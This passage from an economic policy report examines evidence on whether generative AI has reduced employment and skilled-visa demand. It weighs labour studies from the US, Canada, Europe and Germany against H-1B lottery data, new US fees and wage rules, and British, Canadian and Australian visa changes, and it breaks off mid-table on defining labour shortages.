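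This uncertainty matters more for skilled visas than for the whole labour market, because most jobs these visas cover require a degree. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment fell only slightly more in jobs that were more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The 19% figure partly reflects a comparison between graduate office jobs and manual or service jobs that few skilled visas cover.

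The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole because it contains few very small firms and follows only firms that survived, whose employment grew faster than national employment. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group of young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised study, attributes the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey.

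### The US jobs that lost young workers

Dominski and colleagues used another government survey, the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. They compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 to see whether employment changed more in occupations whose exposure had risen more, after adjusting for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workers. They report results per standard deviation of the rise in exposure, which is about 12 points on their scale, roughly the gap between the average office-support job and the average computing job.

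For each standard deviation, total employment fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so their losses alone would lower total employment by about 2%. In three-year periods that ended before ChatGPT's release, the same comparison shows a fall of only 0.7% among young workers. However, the 8% figure depends heavily on the first two quarters of 2026, and comparisons that end in 2025 show falls of 3% to 5%.

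The fall was concentrated among young people without a degree, for whom it was about 10%. For young graduates the estimate is 3%, with a margin of error that includes both no fall and a fall of 9%. Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the effect on workers under 30, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computing and mathematical jobs, which dominate the H-1B, account for only 2%. This small share means that the number of young programmers changed, on balance, about as much as the make-up of the computing workforce would predict, not that young programmers did well.

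The number of experienced graduates (aged 30 to 49) in exposed occupations rose by about 4.5% per standard deviation of exposure, but unemployment among graduates of all ages rose by about half a percentage point. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so these graduates had lost or left exposed jobs. Employers may have been replacing some experienced people with others. People on sponsored visas who lost their jobs would face a deadline even if their occupation was growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

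In 2025, an earlier version of Dominski and Lee's study linked rising AI exposure to lower employment and higher unemployment overall, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025). With a new exposure measure and later data, neither overall effect is clear.

### Canada and Europe

In Canada, AI exposure has made little difference to overall employment. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, used Statistics Canada's monthly labour force survey up to December 2025. Employment in jobs with high AI exposure and low complementarity had risen since November 2022 by about 10% for men and 5% for women, which was not significantly different from the growth in other jobs. The number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, again with no clear difference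 by exposure.

Their results for programmers are more useful for judging skilled visas. Mehdi and Frenette grouped ten "coding-intensive" occupations, including software engineers, data scientists and web developers. Employment in this group grew by about 15%, compared with 5% in all other jobs, although the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the growth was among people aged 30 to 49, whose numbers rose by almost 30%. The number of coders under 30 stayed the same, while Canada's population of that age grew by 9%. The ratio of coders aged 30 to 49 to those under 30 rose from about two to one in November 2022 to about three to one three years later.

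Vacancies, the jobs employers are trying to fill, fell much further. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, vacancies for coding jobs fell by about 60% for those requiring three years of experience or less, and by about 30% for those requiring more. In other occupations the corresponding falls were about 45% and 20%, so employers cut back on beginners there too, though somewhat less than in coding. But coding vacancies had grown faster than others in 2021 and 2022, so a larger fall would have been likely even without AI.

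Canadian firms seldom report cutting jobs because of AI. The share of businesses that used it to produce goods or services doubled to 12% in a year, but only about 6% of those users said they had reduced employment as a result, which is less than 1% of all businesses (12% × 6%). These answers don't cover firms that lost customers to a competitor that used AI, or firms that hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

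European research also finds little effect on total employment. In *Who is Afraid of AI?*, a brief first published by the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2026) found that exposure to AI had no detectable effect on the number of people a firm employs, but that more exposed firms shifted towards more skilled workers. If that shift continues, AI could reduce demand for clerks while increasing demand for the kind of worker who qualifies for a skilled visa. Dominski and colleagues also cite studies of official records in the Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers.

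### Pay and tasks

Average pay has risen in occupations exposed to AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean anyone got a raise. Chen and colleagues compared US occupations with above-median exposure with others that had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. By August 2025, exposure had raised average weekly earnings by an estimated $89 in 2010 prices, with almost no effect on unemployment. They concluded that AI had made workers more productive and more valuable.

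A change in who holds the jobs could produce the same result. Suppose an office employs a junior at $30 an hour and a senior at $60, so average pay is $45. If the junior leaves and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $60 although the senior earns no more than before. Dominski and colleagues found this kind of effect. Average hourly pay rose by about 2% per standard deviation of exposure, but pay did not change among workers with the same characteristics. A change in how the survey records very high earnings may also have inflated the estimate by Chen and colleagues. In April 2024 the survey replaced a fixed ceiling on those earnings with the average pay of the top 3%, and many of the best-paid occupations are highly exposed.

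Employers have also changed what they ask people to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and to judge which of them AI could speed up substantially. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. To explain the fall, they divided it into three parts:

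change in exposure = Σ (change in share × old exposure) + Σ (old share × change in exposure) + Σ (change in share × change in exposure)

Each sum covers all types of job. The first part measures the change in average exposure due to hiring moving between jobs, the second measures the change due to tasks changing within jobs, and the third measures the effect of both happening together. Suppose half of all advertisements are for coders, with an exposure of 60, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 20. The average is 40. Coders' share then falls to 40% and their exposure to 50, while nurses' share rises to 60% and their exposure stays at 20, so the new average is 32. The three parts are −4, −5 and +1, which add up to the fall of 8.

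Changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the fall from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in tasks within jobs for 39.5%, and the combination of the two for the rest. For senior jobs, about 71% of the fall came from employers advertising different jobs. For junior jobs, changes in tasks mattered more. A count of visas by occupation would miss changes within jobs, because a programmer whose employer now wants less coding and more contact with clients keeps the same occupation code.

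### Why the results differ

| Study | Data | All workers | Young workers | Computing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | Up 6%; up 4% in most exposed jobs | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 | Leaving them out barely changes the gap |
| Dominski and colleagues | US household survey, early 2023 to early 2026 | No clear change | Down 8% per standard deviation | 2% of the fall |
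| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian household survey, November 2022 to December 2025 | Up at all levels of exposure | Up 5%; no clear gap by exposure | Up 15%; no growth under age 30 |

Some of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Fairlie and Wu, whom Dominski and colleagues cite, found no rise in unemployment among recent US graduates up to the summer of 2026. Young people who never get a job in an exposed occupation do not count as unemployed in that occupation, so employers can hire far fewer beginners without raising the occupation's unemployment rate. The comparison group also affects the results. About two fifths of the fall that Dominski and colleagues measured comes from less exposed occupations, such as nursing, where young people's employment held up or grew.

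The cause is harder to agree on because several other changes affected the same jobs at about the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that pay off only years later, including a lot of software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap for young workers hardly changed. But their measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could miss much of the effect on office work. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, though, which is difficult to explain by interest rates alone.

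Technology companies had also hired unusually fast during the pandemic and began to cut back in late 2022. In the same year, a US tax change stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development, which made programmers more expensive. Neither change can explain the whole fall among young workers, because the fall remains when researchers leave out computing jobs. The estimate by Dominski and colleagues is slightly larger without those jobs.

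However, this test leaves out the jobs that matter most for skilled visas. It is good evidence that something other than a technology slump reduced hiring of young office workers and customer service staff, but it does little to explain why firms hire fewer junior programmers. AI, interest rates, the tax change and the end of the hiring boom could all have reduced demand for them at the same time, and none of these studies isolates AI's effect on programmers.

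Remote work is another possible cause. Beginners are harder to train remotely, and jobs that people can do from home are often exposed to AI. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for the level of remote work in each occupation and its change over the period, the fall among young workers shrank from about 8% to 5%. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI almost disappeared after adjusting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data and still found a link, so the choice of data probably explains some of the disagreement.

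Skilled migrants also differ from the workers with the clearest losses. Many H-1B newcomers are in their late twenties or early thirties and have a graduate degree, whereas the 19% shortfall applies to workers aged 22 to 25. For those aged 26 to 30, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 5 to 7 points relative to the least exposed, depending on the sample, and only the larger estimate is statistically significant. For those aged 31 to 34, it fell by 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. But a 27-year-old who has just finished a master's degree may have no more work experience than a 22-year-old, so estimates by age could understate the effect on foreign graduates.

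### Migrants and AI hiring in Germany

None of these studies reports separate results for migrants. Research on Germany does, though for an earlier kind of AI. It examines whether more immigrants came to places where employers wanted AI skills, and whether migrants there did as well as Germans. *Robots, AI, and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022) summarizes the research, and *The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants* (Giesing, 2023) gives the full methods and results.

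Giesing used a 2% sample of German social security records, which cover employees, jobseekers and people on benefits but not civil servants or the self-employed. A migrant is anyone without German citizenship, and a new arrival is a foreigner who appears in the records for the first time. To measure demand for AI skills, she searched 58 million online job advertisements for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". She then estimated demand in each of about 400 counties from its mix of industries:

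county's AI demand = Σ (industry's share of county jobs × AI's share of the skills that industry asks for)

If a tenth of a county's jobs were in an industry where AI made up 1% of the skills listed in job advertisements, and the rest were in industries where it made up 0.1%, the county's AI demand would be (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 0.19%.

A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because a local boom might attract both AI jobs and immigrants. Giesing therefore used AI demand in the same industries in Switzerland as an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect immigration only through German AI demand. A boom in one German county would hardly affect Swiss demand, and Swiss demand predicted German demand well enough to pass the usual statistical test. Switzerland is an imperfect choice because it has free movement with the EU, despite not being a member, and its economy often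 rises and falls with Germany's.

Between 2014 and 2019, German counties with more demand for AI skills received more immigrants. With the Swiss instrument, the increase is statistically clear for people with low and medium skills but not for graduates. The increase also occurred outside the industries that used AI most, such as information technology and professional services. In those industries, migrants' share of the workforce rose without a clear increase in arrivals. Giesing suggests that migrants already in Germany moved into the AI-intensive industries and that newcomers took the jobs they left. If so, demand for AI skills can increase immigration without bringing in AI specialists.

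The pay gap between migrants and Germans widened at every skill level. Each extra 0.01 percentage points of AI demand was associated with about €31 more a day for German graduates and €17 more for migrant graduates. Giesing describes migrants' pay as falling, but her coefficients add up to a smaller rise. Unemployment fell by about 0.2 points among German graduates and rose very slightly among migrant graduates. The gap widened much more among people with low and medium skills, but it did not clearly widen when she analysed all skill levels together.

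Giesing offers several explanations, including discrimination and migrants' weaker access to professional networks and to information about which skills employers want. She also found that graduates without German citizenship were less likely than German graduates to change industry in response to AI demand. This fits her explanations but doesn't show which of them is right. Industrial robots also widened the pay gap but, unlike AI, did not significantly change the number of immigrants.

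The results for AI probably include other influences. In 2020, AI terms made up only about 0.1% of the skills that German employers asked for, so pay effects of this size are hard to attribute to AI alone. Counties with many AI jobs also tend to be richer. The equations adjust for each county's state and the make-up of its workforce in 2004, but not for every other difference between counties. More than a million people also applied for asylum in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and their arrival could have increased both immigration and migrant unemployment, especially at lower skill levels.

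The data also end three years before ChatGPT was released. They cover employers looking for people to build or run AI systems, and cannot show what happens when a general-purpose system does a programmer's or an accountant's tasks.

### Demand for people who build AI

AI creates jobs for people who develop it, connect it to other software and maintain it, and migrants have taken many of them. The economist Gordon Hanson found in 2021 that foreign-born workers had accounted for more than half of US job growth in AI-related occupations since 2000, as Giesing notes. Hanson also found that places that received more highly educated immigrants later specialised more in AI work. In Germany, Giesing found that AI hiring attracted immigrants. Skilled migrants could therefore help local AI firms grow, and those firms could create jobs that bring in more migrants. Earlier technology had a similar effect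 in Switzerland, where Beerli and colleagues found that places more exposed to computing and communications technology attracted more highly skilled immigrants.

Hanson's finding applies to a broader group than visa holders. "Foreign-born" includes people who arrived as children, came as relatives or became citizens long ago. His "AI-related occupations" are also broad, because he identified them by keywords in US census job titles. An occupation can match a keyword even when many of its workers do ordinary computing work.

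Labels based on skills have the same problem. Giesing's list of AI terms includes "data mining", "biometrics" and "virtual machine". A virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer, has many uses unrelated to AI. Even with these terms included, only about 0.6% of German job advertisements in 2020 asked for at least one AI skill, up from 0.4% in 2014.

H-1B data are no more precise. Amazon, which applies mostly for software developers, needs them to build AI but also for its shops, warehouses and cloud services, and all of these developers have the same occupation code. Across all employers, the Labor Department certified about 286,000 software developer positions in fiscal 2025. If one in ten involved work on AI, that would be about 29,000 positions; if half did, about 143,000.

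This range matters because growth in AI-building jobs can offset losses elsewhere only if those jobs make up a large enough share of the total. Suppose 2 of every 100 sponsored programmers build AI. If demand for them doubles while demand for the other 98 falls by 5%, total demand falls from 100 programmers to about 97. If 50 of the 100 build AI, the same changes raise the total to about 148.

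## Why skilled visa applications have fallen

Applications for skilled visas have fallen sharply, but employment in the jobs AI can do has not. Employers submitted 38.5% fewer entries to the US H-1B lottery in March 2026 than a year earlier. In the US payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 4% higher in June 2026 than when ChatGPT came out. In the same years, several governments made skilled visas more expensive, harder to qualify for or slower to obtain.

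### How large the fall is

Employers submitted 343,981 valid registrations for the fiscal 2026 H-1B lottery and 211,600 for fiscal 2027, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Of the registrations USCIS selected for 2027, only 17.7% were for jobs at the lowest of four wage levels. People with advanced degrees from US universities made up 71.5% of those selected, up from 57%.

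H-1B registrations by large Indian IT companies fell sharply, from 8,886 to 759 at Infosys and from 5,955 to 284 at Tata Consultancy Services, according to EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026). Registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms together fell by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055, but this accounts for only about 17% of the national fall (22,891 of 132,381). Registrations by all other employers fell by 34%.

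Registrations had already fallen by more than half before 2026. They peaked at more than 780,000 for fiscal 2024, partly because some people were entered more than once, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026). In March 2024, USCIS began selecting people instead of registrations, so extra entries no longer helped. A year later, the fee for each registration rose from $10 to $215. Both changes help explain the fall to 343,981, but they already applied in March 2025, so they cannot explain the drop that followed.

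The number of new H-1B workers under the cap has not fallen with registrations. In July 2026, USCIS announced that it had received enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places. The lottery drew about four registrations for each place in fiscal 2026 and two and a half in fiscal 2027, so the fall in registrations reduced the number of unsuccessful candidates.

British work visas fell even further, measured by visas granted rather than applications. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes*, an economist's submission to a parliamentary committee, cites Home Office figures showing 62% fewer grants in the year to June 2026 than at their peak in the year to December 2023. The figures cover all work visas, including those for workers' partners and children.

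### What each statistic counts

| Statistic | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An employer's entry of one person in the H-1B lottery | Whether the person gets a visa |
| Certified application (LCA) | Positions an employer says it intends to fill with H-1B workers | Whether it goes on to petition for anyone |
| Petition | An employer's request to USCIS to employ a particular person | Whether USCIS approves it |
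| Approval or grant | Official permission to work or enter | Whether the person takes the job |
| Arrival | A person entering the country | Workers who were already there on another visa |

Mixing these figures can produce large errors. The Labor Department certified 910,968 positions in fiscal 2025, and employers submitted 211,600 registrations in March 2026. Someone who treated both as "H-1B applications" would wrongly report a 77% fall. Altindag, Nunley and Seals (2026), in *Mobile Foreigners*, counted more than 8 million requested workers in certified applications from 2017 to 2024, about a million a year. The total far exceeds the cap because employers also file applications to renew a worker's status, change the terms of a job or hire someone from another sponsor, and because some employers are exempt from it.

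The same worker can also appear under different years in the lottery and approval statistics. Suppose an employer registers a graduate in March 2026 and petitions for her in May, USCIS approves the petition in July, and she starts work in October. She is counted in fiscal 2027 in the lottery statistics but in fiscal 2026 in the approval statistics, because USCIS decided her case before the new fiscal year began on 1 October. The figures for "2026" in the two series therefore cover different groups of people.

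Location can also differ between the two datasets, because LCAs record where the person will work, whereas USCIS records the employer's address. If a New Jersey consultancy places programmers with a client in Texas, the LCA data count them in Texas and the approval data count them in New Jersey.

Counting family members can exaggerate a fall in the number of workers. If 100 workers bring 80 relatives one year, and 80 workers bring 20 relatives the next, the number of visas falls by 44% but the number of workers by only 20%.

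### New US rules since September 2025

| Date | Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Could it affect the March 2026 lottery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad | Renewed to September 2027, but suspended | Yes |
| February 2026 | Lottery favours higher wage levels | In force | Yes |
| March 2026 | Higher required wages | Proposed | Only if employers expected it |
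| August 2026 | $103,265 fee for all petitions under the cap | Proposed | No |
| September 2026 | Scrutiny of employers that lay off US workers | In force | No |

President Trump announced the $100,000 fee on 19 September 2025. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, the fee at first seemed to cover all new petitions, but in October USCIS explained that it applied only to people outside the United States. Employers did not have to pay it to renew a worker's status or to move a foreign student already in the country onto an H-1B.

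Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that it fell within the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, which had brought the case, appealed. On 8 June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had also sued. He held that the fee was a tax that Congress had not authorised, as CUPA-HR's *Appeals Court Keeps H-1B Fee Blocked During Ongoing Appeals Process* (2026) explains.

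The University of Michigan International Center told foreign staff in *Federal Judge Blocks $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visa Applications* (2026) that the government could charge the fee again from 12 June while an appeals court considered its request to suspend the ruling. Raymond reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026) that the court rejected the request on 24 July.

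Trump nevertheless extended the restriction on 18 September 2026 to 21 September 2027. Twelve days later, a judge in a third case issued a preliminary injunction because the government had not followed the required procedure, and the Department of Homeland Security suspended the fee. The fee was still suspended on 23 November, when AIP last updated its guide, but a higher court could reinstate it.

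The proposed $103,265 fee would apply to every petition under the cap, including those for foreign students already in the United States. By law, immigration fees may recover only the cost of the service. The government argues that this includes the costs of the Labor, Justice and State departments, and AIP expects lawsuits over that interpretation.

The Labor Department's proposal to raise the prevailing wage, the least an employer may pay, would affect beginners most. This minimum depends on the job's occupation, location and seniority. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report of 14 October, says that the minimum for entry-level jobs would rise from about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th. The department estimated that employers would pay $1.46 billion more in the first year.

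When Trump renewed the fee, he also signed an order directing the State, Labor and Homeland Security departments to consider whether an employer has laid off "similarly situated" US workers in the past year or plans to do so. According to IANS's *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee, targets layoffs* (2026), the check applies to LCAs, petitions, visas and entry, but layoffs do not automatically lead to rejection. The Labor Department also had 30 days to start reviewing LCAs already filed.

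### How much the US rules explain

The best evidence on the fee comes from employers outside the lottery, such as universities. In the first eight months of the fee, they filed 91% fewer initial petitions for workers who would collect their visas at a US consulate, according to the October report by the Congressional Research Service. The new lottery rules cannot explain this fall, because they don't apply to these employers. AI is also unlikely to explain such a sudden fall. It would reduce a university's demand for a researcher in Boston about as much as for one in Bangalore, but the university would pay the $100,000 fee only for the researcher in Bangalore.

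Some of these petitions may only be delayed, because employers had reason to wait for the courts. The 91% figure also doesn't cover people already in the United States. If petitions for them held steady over the same months, the evidence that the fee caused the decline would be even stronger.

The fee probably explains much of the fall at the IT outsourcing firms too. Before the new lottery began, an analysis in the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* predicted that it would help outsourcing companies, which seldom petition for workers at the lowest wage level, and hurt foreign students graduating from US universities. Instead, the largest outsourcing firms cut their registrations by 92%, and the share of selected people with advanced US degrees rose. Both results are consistent with the fee, which employers can avoid by hiring someone who has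 studied in the United States. The firms may also have cut registrations for other reasons, such as moving work to India.

The 34% fall in registrations from everyone else is harder to explain. Many of their candidates were probably foreign students in the United States, to whom the $100,000 fee did not apply. But the new lottery gave junior jobs worse odds, so some employers may have decided that beginners were no longer worth registering. Others may have used different visas. In *H-1B Cap Reached* (Wolfsdorf, 2026), an immigration lawyer suggests alternatives such as the L-1, for staff transferred from a company's foreign office, and the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. Firms may also have wanted fewer beginners because of AI.

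The new lottery would have lowered the share of entry-level jobs among selected registrations even if employers had registered exactly the same people, so the low share doesn't show whether employers wanted fewer beginners. Suppose 30 of every 100 registrations are for entry-level jobs with one ticket each, and the other 70 average 2.5 tickets each. Entry-level jobs then account for 30 of 205 tickets, or about 15%, although they make up 30% of registrations. Finding out whether employers wanted fewer beginners would require the wage levels of everyone they registered.

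The payroll data give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by up to 7 points relative to the least exposed between late 2022 and mid-2026, or about 2 points a year. If AI caused all of this and demand for H-1B workers followed the same path, a firm with 100 such workers would cut about 2 positions a year. If a fifth of its staff left each year, it would hire 18 replacements instead of 20, or 10% fewer.

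If firms first made this cut between the March 2025 and March 2026 lotteries, AI would account for about 34,000 of the 132,000 lost registrations, or a quarter. If they had already been shrinking at that rate for years, their hiring would fall only as fast as their staff, by 2% a year, and AI would account for about 7,000, or a twentieth. The true share could lie outside this range, because AI agents improved quickly in 2025 and firms that needed fewer beginners may have cut back first on those who required a visa.

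### Britain, Canada and Australia

The number of British work visas started to fall well before the thresholds rose in July 2025. In March 2024, the government stopped newly recruited care workers from bringing their partners and children. In April, it raised the general minimum salary for new Skilled Worker applicants from £26,200 to £38,700. The 62% fall covers two and a half years, and the July 2025 changes could have affected only the last year.

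Portes attributes the earlier rise in migration from outside the EU partly to how Britain funds social care and higher education. Many of the visas granted at the peak went to care workers and their families. AI cannot do physical care such as washing and dressing people, so it is unlikely to explain why those visas disappeared. A separate series of visas granted to programmers, accountants and engineers, excluding their families, would be much more useful for measuring AI's effect than the 62% figure.

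In October 2024, Canada's government cut its target for new permanent residents in 2025 from 500,000 to 395,000, and the OECD later counted almost exactly that number. The government sets the number of economic immigrants in the same way, so the fall from 2024 reflects a political decision rather than a change in what employers wanted.

Australia also fixes its permanent intake in advance. The total stayed at 185,000 places in 2025–26, but IT workers now have lower priority within it. An official of the Australian Computer Society, which assesses IT migrants' skills, told a parliamentary inquiry in August 2026 that processing had slowed noticeably since November 2025, as the government prioritised teachers, builders and engineers. Information Age's *Skilled migrant visas 'slowing down actively in IT'* (2026) reports her estimate that 10,000 people had passed the society's assessment without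 being invited to apply.

The estimate comes from a survey by a body with an interest in the outcome, and official figures on visas granted to IT workers would be better evidence. Still, it shows how visas can fall while demand continues. The head of one technology consultancy told the inquiry that three or four years earlier, the government had taken six months to process one of his sponsored workers, but another with very similar qualifications had been waiting for more than 18 months. The firm still wanted the second worker, whose pending application would not appear in a count of visas granted.

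### Why timing cannot identify AI's effect

Comparing H-1B numbers before and after ChatGPT's release or the arrival of AI agents does not show whether AI reduced them, because the rules keep changing. No two of the last four lotteries worked the same way. USCIS first stopped rewarding multiple entries, then raised the registration fee, and then introduced the new selection method while the $100,000 fee was in force. Each change could reduce registrations even if employers wanted just as many workers.

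The timing of the fall does not fit a simple explanation based on AI. H-1B registrations peaked in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, and British work visas peaked in the year to December 2023. AI could still have reduced demand later, as it improved and firms learned to use it, but so could the visa rules that governments introduced at the same time.

In its proclamation of September 2026, the administration attributes the fall in registrations to the fee and the new lottery together. As EconoTimes points out, the published figures do not show how much each contributed, or why particular companies registered fewer people. The administration also has an interest in crediting its own policy.

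Policy and AI can also reinforce each other. Suppose a firm can employ a foreign junior for $80,000 a year, or have AI and its senior staff do the same work for $85,000. It hires the junior, but if a new wage rule raises the junior's cost to $90,000, it uses AI instead. The firm would have kept the junior without the new rule and might have paid the higher wage without AI, so there is no correct way to divide the lost job between the two causes.

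The layoff order will make future data harder to interpret. If a company replaces some of its American programmers with AI and then tries to sponsor a foreign engineer, officials must take the layoffs into account. They may refuse the petition, or the company may not file one. The visa would then be lost because of the order, even though AI led to the layoffs. The order could affect the March 2027 lottery, but it came too late to explain the fall in 2026.

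### A comparison that could isolate AI

A better test would compare occupations with different exposure to AI within the same visa class, before and after AI became useful. Changes that affect all occupations equally, such as a general rise in fees, would then cancel out:

estimated AI effect = change in highly exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If sponsored jobs for programmers fell by 30% and those for laboratory scientists by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 20 percentage points. This method is called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years.

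The $100,000 fee may affect programmers and scientists differently, because IT outsourcing firms hire many programmers from abroad. Researchers could remove the fee's effect by comparing only programmers and scientists already in the United States, and the lottery's effect by including only those hired by universities and other exempt employers. However, the result might not apply to companies like Amazon or Infosys, and a cut in research grants could reduce the number of scientists hired, regardless of AI.

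Private companies' LCAs from before September 2025 were not affected by the fee or the new lottery. They also list the occupation and are not subject to the cap. But that period includes the rise in interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom, which affected programmers more than most other professionals. Researchers would have to compare programmers with other workers in the same industry, or check whether similar downturns before ChatGPT had the same effect.

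Approved petitions under the cap are a poor measure of AI's effect on demand for skilled workers. If employers register fewer programmers, everyone else has a better chance in the lottery. Approvals for engineers then rise even if demand for engineers stays the same, so the gap between the two occupations exaggerates AI's effect. Registrations don't have this problem because employers submit them before the cap applies.

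In Britain, researchers would also have to compare the same occupations over time. Many of the below-degree-level occupations that lost eligibility in July 2025 have low exposure to AI. Including them would show applications for less exposed jobs falling sharply because of the rule change, which could hide a fall in applications for programming jobs or make AI appear to increase demand for programmers.

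### How mortgages raised demand for H-1B workers

Altindag and colleagues found that rising mortgage rates increased demand for H-1B workers. The average US mortgage rate rose from 2.65% in January 2021 to 7.79% in October 2023. Americans who had borrowed at the low rate usually had to give up that loan if they moved, so taking a job in another city became much more expensive. Employers that could no longer attract these workers requested more foreign ones.

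The study compared local labour markets from 2017 to 2024. For each destination, Altindag and colleagues calculated how much more a typical newcomer would have to pay each month per $100,000 borrowed:

extra payment = Σ (origin's share of newcomers × (new payment at destination − old payment at origin))

Suppose 60% of a city's newcomers usually come from a place where owners pay $420 a month and 40% from a place where they pay $440, while a new mortgage in the city costs $700. The extra payment is (0.6 × $280) + (0.4 × $260) = $272. The shares come from moves between 2015 and 2019, so people's reactions to higher rates could not have affected them.

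After 2022, a one-standard-deviation rise in this extra payment reduced arrivals of graduates who owned homes by about 6% of their earlier average, while requests for new H-1B workers, as measured by LCAs, rose by about 20% of theirs. Graduates who rented, and so had no cheap mortgage to lose, moved as much as before, which makes it unlikely that the destinations had simply become less attractive. The number of foreign students did not rise in the same pattern, which counts against a general recovery in immigration after the pandemic as the explanation.

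For every 100 American graduates who did not move, employers requested about 14 more H-1B workers, but only about 3 more were approved. The results come from comparing places, so they do not show that demand for H-1B workers rose nationally.

The main change came in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release, which makes AI's effect harder to measure. If employers in a city wanted fewer programmers because of AI, but fewer Americans would move there because of their mortgages, requests for H-1B workers might not change. If mortgage rates fall and Americans start moving again, employers in these places may request fewer H-1B workers even if AI has no effect on their hiring, and the drop could be wrongly attributed to AI.

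## What "skill" and "shortage" mean in visa rules

Governments decide which jobs employers can fill from abroad mainly by asking whether the work is skilled and whether there is a shortage of workers. Neither word has a fixed meaning, so officials rely on measures they can check, such as qualification levels or rising pay. AI can make these measures misleading. Britain is a useful case because it redefined both terms in 2025, and its official advisers have explained in detail how they applied the new definitions.

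### Three ways to define skill

Visa rules measure skill by the qualifications a job requires, its pay, or whether the occupation is on an official list. The UK Skilled Worker visa uses all three.

The qualification level applies to the job, not the person. A plumber with a doctorate still works in an occupation below degree level, so an employer can sponsor them only if plumbing is on a shortage list. Before July 2025 the minimum was level 3, equivalent to A levels, the exams pupils take at about 18. The government raised it to degree level as part of a plan to reduce net migration, which had reached a record 906,000 in the year to June 2023, according to *Temporary Shortage List* (2025). This was the first of two reports by the Migration Advisory Committee, the independent body that advises the government on migration.

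Deciding an occupation's skill level takes judgment. The visa system classed 178 occupations as mid-skilled (levels 3 to 5), but the committee thought only 151 belonged there. It also recommended making an exception for construction project managers by continuing to class them as degree-level.

Pay is easier to check, but Britain's two minimum salaries have different purposes. The committee's *Review of salary requirements*, published in December 2025, explains that the general minimum of £41,700 limits the migration of people who would contribute less to public finances. The occupation's going rate stops employers from underpaying migrants for their type of work. In April 2024, the government raised the going rate from the 25th percentile of the occupation's pay to the median. It will return to the 25th percentile from spring 2027, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget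 unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*, which reproduces parts of the October 2026 Budget.

Suppose a quarter of the workers in an occupation earn less than £44,000 and half earn less than £52,000. An employer offering £47,000 would fail the present test but pass the new one, as long as the general minimum stays below £47,000 when the government updates it. The change will help employers in cheaper regions and make it easier to sponsor people early in their careers. If AI mainly reduces demand for beginners, Britain will be making the visa easier to get for the graduates whose jobs are least secure.

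A minimum salary can exclude jobs affected by AI without a rule change, because jobs stop qualifying when their pay falls below it. But pay may fall late or not at all. A salary test would not have detected the fall in hiring of young US workers, because base pay in jobs exposed to AI kept pace with pay in other jobs.

A list lets the government name the jobs it wants, but occupation codes can be too broad. One British code covers several electrical trades, and the committee wanted access only for the overhead line workers in it.

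### Why no single number shows a shortage

In economics, a shortage exists when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Pay normally rises until more people apply or some employers give up hiring. A lasting shortage suggests that something prevents this, such as long training or a limit on what employers can pay. Nobody can observe a shortage directly, so officials look for signs of one.

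| Indicator | Possible sign of a shortage | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Employers advertise more jobs | Staff leave often, so firms keep advertising the same posts |
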